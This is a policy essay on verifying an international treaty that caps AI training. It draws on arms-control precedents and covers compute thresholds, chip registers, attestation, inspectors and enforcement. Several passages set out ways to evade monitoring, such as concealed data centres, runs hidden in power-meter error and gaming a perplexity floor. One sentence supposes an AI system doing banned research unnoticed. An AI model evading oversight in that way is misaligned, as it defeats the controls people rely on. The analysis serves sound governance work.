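Suppose training runs are limited to 10²⁶ operations, the level above which President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report them. If a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and the developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, one chip completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so a run at the limit takes about 29,000 chips. A year later, better algorithms will let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain each year, while Ho and colleagues estimated about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025).

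| Years after the limit is set | Chips for the same capability in 100 days, threefold yearly gain | Chips for the same capability in 100 days, sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 130 |
| 4 | 360 | 22 |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 advanced chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the sixfold rate, a banned run would become hard to find in about two years and very hard in four. The gains may slow, because much of the research depends on large experiments that a treaty would restrict. Faster chips would make runs harder to find, since each run would need fewer of them.

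There is already evidence that the erosion matters. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A cap at that level would have allowed most of a leading company's models in a year of very fast progress. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' compute had usually been too high, so outsiders might have believed that the cap was working.

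Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both statements can be true if companies need most of their chips for experiments rather than the final training run. In that case, limiting a company's total research computing might slow it down even if limiting the size of single runs would not.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested a different measure, perplexity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. As a language model reads a passage, it gives a probability to each possible next word. If it gives the correct word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. When the probabilities vary, the perplexity is one divided by their geometric mean. Better models have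 lower perplexity, so a limit would set the lowest perplexity a model could have.

A perplexity floor would not weaken over time as a compute cap does, because it limits the result of training rather than the compute used. Inspectors could also measure perplexity during a run and stop the run when it reached the floor. Kaplan, whose company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he thinks perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects a floor to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. That can make a model much better at tasks such as programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

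Kaplan's objection is serious because a developer could stop just above the floor and then add dangerous skills through reinforcement learning. A compute cap would at least count the operations used in that training. Neither the floor nor the cap covers the abilities a finished model gains by computing for longer when it answers.

The chemical convention's general purpose criterion bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, even if the convention's lists are out of date. It therefore banned the Novichok agents years before members added them to a schedule. A compute threshold alone has no equivalent rule. If the cap is 10²⁶ operations, a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ is legal regardless of what the resulting model can do.

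The MIRI draft contains a general rule in which the parties promise not to develop superintelligence "by any means". The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

Purpose is also a poor test for AI because dangerous abilities can be unintended. Nobody stockpiles sarin by accident, but a company could train a model to write office software and discover that it can also hack into power stations. A general rule for AI would therefore have to cover what a model can do, whatever its developer intended, and would depend on tests that may miss some abilities. Even so, the chemical convention's separation of inspection from prohibition looks worth copying. Its schedules guide inspections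 but do not define what is illegal. A compute threshold could likewise determine which models to inspect, while a separate rule prohibited dangerous abilities in models of any size.

### What to declare

Syria's chemical declaration was false, and inspectors learned by how much only after ten years and a revolution. Chips are easier to trace than shells filled in secret, because very few factories make most of them. Scher and colleagues note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Monitors could compare a country's declared chips with the makers' sales records, as UN inspectors did with Iraq's growth medium.

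The MIRI draft would give governments 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would then submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and interconnections, and update it at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until their destruction was certified.

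The rules cover existing chips as well as new ones because Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding some. Voluntary registration would not remove that suspicion. They also want the chips in fewer places, partly so that other countries could disable them more easily if a member broke out of the treaty. Defence ministries would object to handing over what amounts to a list of targets. The START I treaty of 1991 eased a similar worry by keeping the coordinates of missile sites in a classified annex, but Washington and Moscow already knew where most of each other's missiles were.

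### Proving what a chip computed

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early survey of ways one country could catch another training a banned model. It sorts ten methods by the cooperation each requires. Five require none: satellite and infrared images, informants, electricity use, customs records and financial records. Three require permission to visit data centres, chip factories or AI companies. The last two depend on the chips themselves, which would report their location or a banned use.

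They also described a way to evade each method. A government could bury a data centre and pump its heat into a lake, or build it inside a power station, where heavy electricity use would attract no attention.

The survey's closest precedent for a chip that reports on its owner is a graphics card Nvidia sold in 2021, which slowed down when it detected software for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The precedent is discouraging because Nvidia accidentally switched the limit off in one software release, and by 2022 miners had a program that bypassed it. Those miners were hobbyists and small businesses, with far fewer resources than a government.

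*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups verification methods into six layers. Each layer should be able to show independently whether declared work follows the rules and whether there is any undeclared work, so that a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Each side must trust the chips' makers, and old chips may need replacing |
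| Network taps | Devices that both sides have checked copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Monitors estimate a site's total computing, then rerun samples of the declared work | Small runs can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report cheating through protected channels | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
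| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues think that governments could use the last three layers with little preparation. The first three could probably be circumvented until researchers make much more progress. This is a problem because the methods that are ready are also the slow ones. The first important defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme left seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the convention, whereas a training run lasts a few months.

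Signed chip records, which engineers call attestation, could be much faster. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, where the owner cannot read it. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software is genuine. When it runs a program, it computes a fingerprint of the code and data, a short string that changes completely if a single character is changed. It then signs the fingerprint with its key, and anyone with the manufacturer's matching public key can confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.

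The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the code. But if inspectors later ask to see what the chips ran, the developer cannot show them a harmless substitute, because the fingerprints would not match.

Somebody still has to examine the real code, and Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest doing this in a neutral data centre that the two sides build and guard together. The developer would send its code, data and model there in encrypted form. The machines would confirm that the fingerprints matched, run the tests and release only the results. An inspector could learn that a run had stayed under the limit without learning how the developer trained the model.

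The signature is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. China would have to believe records from Nvidia's chips, and the United States would have to believe records from Huawei's. Neither could check by taking a chip apart, since a full examination destroys it. Harack and colleagues therefore put more hope in separate devices on the cables between the chips. These can use older, simpler electronics that two rivals could inspect or even manufacture together, and a focused effort might produce them in months. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data centre computing today, but that it would probably be possible after five years of serious work. The forecast rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will learn to spread large runs over many small sites, but most of the equipment it depends on does not exist.

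The methods also fit some limits much better than others. Baker and colleagues designed theirs to catch runs that use thousands of chips for several months. At the rate in the example above, a run at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 290 chips for 100 days. That is under 3 per cent of the chips in a 10,000-chip data centre, and a power meter could easily miss it.

Scher and colleagues would rely on much closer control. Monitors would watch the declared sites continuously and might also restrict the connections between chips, because training needs chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does. If monitors could not be sure what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI paper (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), argued that physical access can often replace technology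 that is not ready. That is probably correct, but physical access is what governments and companies least want to give.

### Inspectors and secrets

American drug companies feared that a visitor might leave with a few cells. Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to show the treaty's technical staff all of its code and training data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve in writing. They could not remove data or storage devices, and the site would log everything they looked at. But an expert who reads a rival's training code can remember the important parts. A treaty that stopped AI progress would make those secrets less valuable, but they would regain their value if it collapsed.

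Past treaties have used two main models for choosing inspectors. From 1988, thirty Americans lived for 13 years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead uses international civil servants, who work for the OPCW. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. They found that two-party treaties used each other's inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors nearly half the time. The paper recommends a new body modelled on the OPCW, which would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing and send inspectors mainly when something looked wrong.

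The International Atomic Energy Agency already relies heavily on equipment to monitor nuclear sites, including more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviews the agency's methods one by one to see what inspectors of AI development could learn from them.

Finding inspectors for AI may be harder than it was for gas or uranium. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW already loses experienced people because it limits service to seven years.

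Daley has the strictest view on secrecy. Managed access still relies on inspectors to ignore whatever else they notice, so he wants "filterability", where the evidence of compliance is technically separate from everything else and the inspected country can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A single statement that a site obeyed the limit may reveal very little, but a year of them could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its chips are, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite pictures and job advertisements. A government also has to consider what a rival's future AI could infer from records that the rival stores today.

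Daley points to work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says this work does not show that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools could make rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Trials could settle much of this dispute because it is about engineering.

### Companies in the drafting

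The chemical companies tested the convention's forms and inspection procedures in their own plants while diplomats were still negotiating. An AI company could go further by hiding a forbidden training run among its ordinary work and inviting a team to find it. Baker and colleagues call for something similar, with pilot projects at companies and paid experts who try to defeat the checks.

Some companies would have to take part anyway. Harack and colleagues think new security features inside chips might need active help from Nvidia and Huawei, which are on opposite sides of the rivalry the treaty would manage. They also expect some firms to welcome common standards, because a company that sells in many countries would rather satisfy one set of checks than several.

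How much AI companies helped with a treaty would depend on what it still let them sell. MIRI's proposed freeze would stop the leading developers' main business, so they would have strong reason to fight it. Requiring them to pass agreed tests before the largest training runs would cost them much less.

Involving companies is risky because the people who help build the instruments learn their weaknesses, and some of those people will later be inspected themselves. Daley suggests giving the sensitive tests to a panel that both sides trust, which would publish its conclusions and margins of error but keep the methods secret. His second reason for testing early is that opponents of a treaty can cite any imaginable evasion as proof that the treaty is unverifiable. This is harder to do when people have already tried the evasion and measured how well it works.

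Researchers could start testing ways to verify limits on AI before governments agree to them, though they will have less time than the scientists who did this for nuclear testing. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later used the results in the test ban treaty of 1996.

### What outsiders lose

The chemical convention restricted trade with non-members, which gave American companies a reason to lobby for it. The MIRI draft would go much further. Members could not normally sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside the treaty. A member that left would have to give a year's notice and either surrender its chip clusters or destroy them under supervision.

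The supply of chips is so concentrated that this would put great pressure on most countries, but much less on the two that matter most, the United States and China. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and China is building its own supply chain. If either country left, nobody could force it to hand over its data centres, so the exit rule would bind only weaker countries. Other governments may also object to depending on a council that initially has two members for their computing, as they objected to President Bush's 2 per cent reserve of gas.

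Rewards might make limits on AI easier to accept. The case studies by Wasil and colleagues show that the IAEA helps its members with nuclear power and medicine, and that the OPCW helps its members with peaceful chemistry. They also show that the IAEA reserves board seats for different regions. An AI treaty could offer members computing time or the use of approved models.

Taiwan poses a special difficulty because it makes most of the advanced chips and Beijing does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors work there through a three-way arrangement with the United States, although Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China would have to accept something similar for chips.

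### Permitted research

The biological convention sets no limit on protective work, which left room for the secret American germ factory, while the chemical convention allows each member one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals. An AI treaty could give each country a similar fixed allowance of computing for defensive work at named sites. The allowance would need strict security rules because a model, unlike a chemical stockpile, can be stolen by copying it.

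The MIRI draft has no fixed allowance. Instead, the director-general could approve exceptions for activities such as safety testing, medicine and self-driving cars, even above the cap, unless the United States or China objected. Military and intelligence data centres could also have fewer foreign inspectors and more automated checks. Governments would certainly demand this, but it is the riskiest concession in the text. Known violators of the Chemical Weapons Convention used military and state sites, and a government that wanted to cheat on an AI treaty would probably do the same.

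Scher and colleagues would also ban some research outright, including methods that make training much more efficient and designs for better chips. Diplomats and their military advisers have refused such bans before, at the League of Nations and in the talks on germ weapons. Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is normally a bad idea, but think it necessary here because of the erosion shown in the table above. With a sixfold gain each year, a forbidden run would need only about 22 chips after four years, barely more than the 16 that anyone could own without monitoring. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues call undesirable even if possible.

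The research ban would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 researchers at the leading AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, and propose to interview them and track where they work. That might reveal a large secret programme, but a handful of people with a new idea and ordinary hardware could escape notice, and so could an AI system that did the research itself. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that it was not obvious existing models could advance the research much. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a treaty signed now would need to limit how people use the strongest existing models as well as how they train new ones.

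### Changing the rules

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its schedules of controlled chemicals in 2019, 22 years after it took effect. A limit on training compute would need updating much sooner, because more efficient training methods would weaken it. Under the MIRI draft treaty, the director-general could lower a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. The first full review would come after three years. If training efficiency rose sixfold each year, the original threshold would by then allow the equivalent of 216 times as much training.

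The veto therefore favours whichever government wants looser rules. If the two governments disagree, the existing threshold stays in place and permits more each year as efficiency improves. Negotiators could reverse this by having the threshold fall automatically each year, at the best current estimate of the efficiency gain, unless both governments agreed to hold it steady. However, each cut would bring smaller data centres under inspection, and companies would have to plan around a limit they could not know in advance. Officials would also have a reason to dispute the estimate, but that would be easier to resolve than a dispute over whether to have a limit.

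Every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one, so Baker advises setting up a limited system for AI soon, with powers that governments can extend quickly. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version of their treaty, which starts with measures to build confidence and openness. They worry that chips will spread and secret sites will multiply if the process is slow.

### After a violation

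Russia's Security Council veto limits what can follow a breach of the chemical convention, and the MIRI draft has a similar problem. A challenge inspection would need the agreement of the whole council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. This is weaker than the chemical convention, under which no single country can stop an inspection. Scher and colleagues expect each power to rely on its own intelligence services to detect violations by the other, helped by all the data the treaty's technical body collects.

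Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns of computing trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. They found that governments do not call challenge inspections when the suspect has a great power behind it. False alarms would be common at first, and a great power could still refuse to admit inspectors. But refusing a routine inspection would look worse than rejecting a rival's accusation, which any government can dismiss as politics.

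The MIRI draft would let members take "Protective Actions" if they had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. Normally they would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A coalition might do this to a small country, but doing it to the United States or China would risk a nuclear war, so the threat would not deter the two governments whose compliance matters most.

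Scher and colleagues also mention that the two powers could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either permanently shut down the other's chips. Using a switch would not require a vote, but the same chips may serve hospitals and banks, and a general would be tempted to use the switch at the start of an unrelated war. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any device that both monitors and punishes, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

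The main penalty for a great power would therefore be that its rival resumed training too. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this is enough to sustain a deal if the rival learns of the cheating early. Daley points out that if monitors detect a run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the detection comes too late to serve as a warning. He wants signed records while a run is under way, quick challenges, and penalties that increase by stages, such as extra inspections and then the loss of access to the other side's market. He also wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Washington had no such agreement to invoke over the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak.
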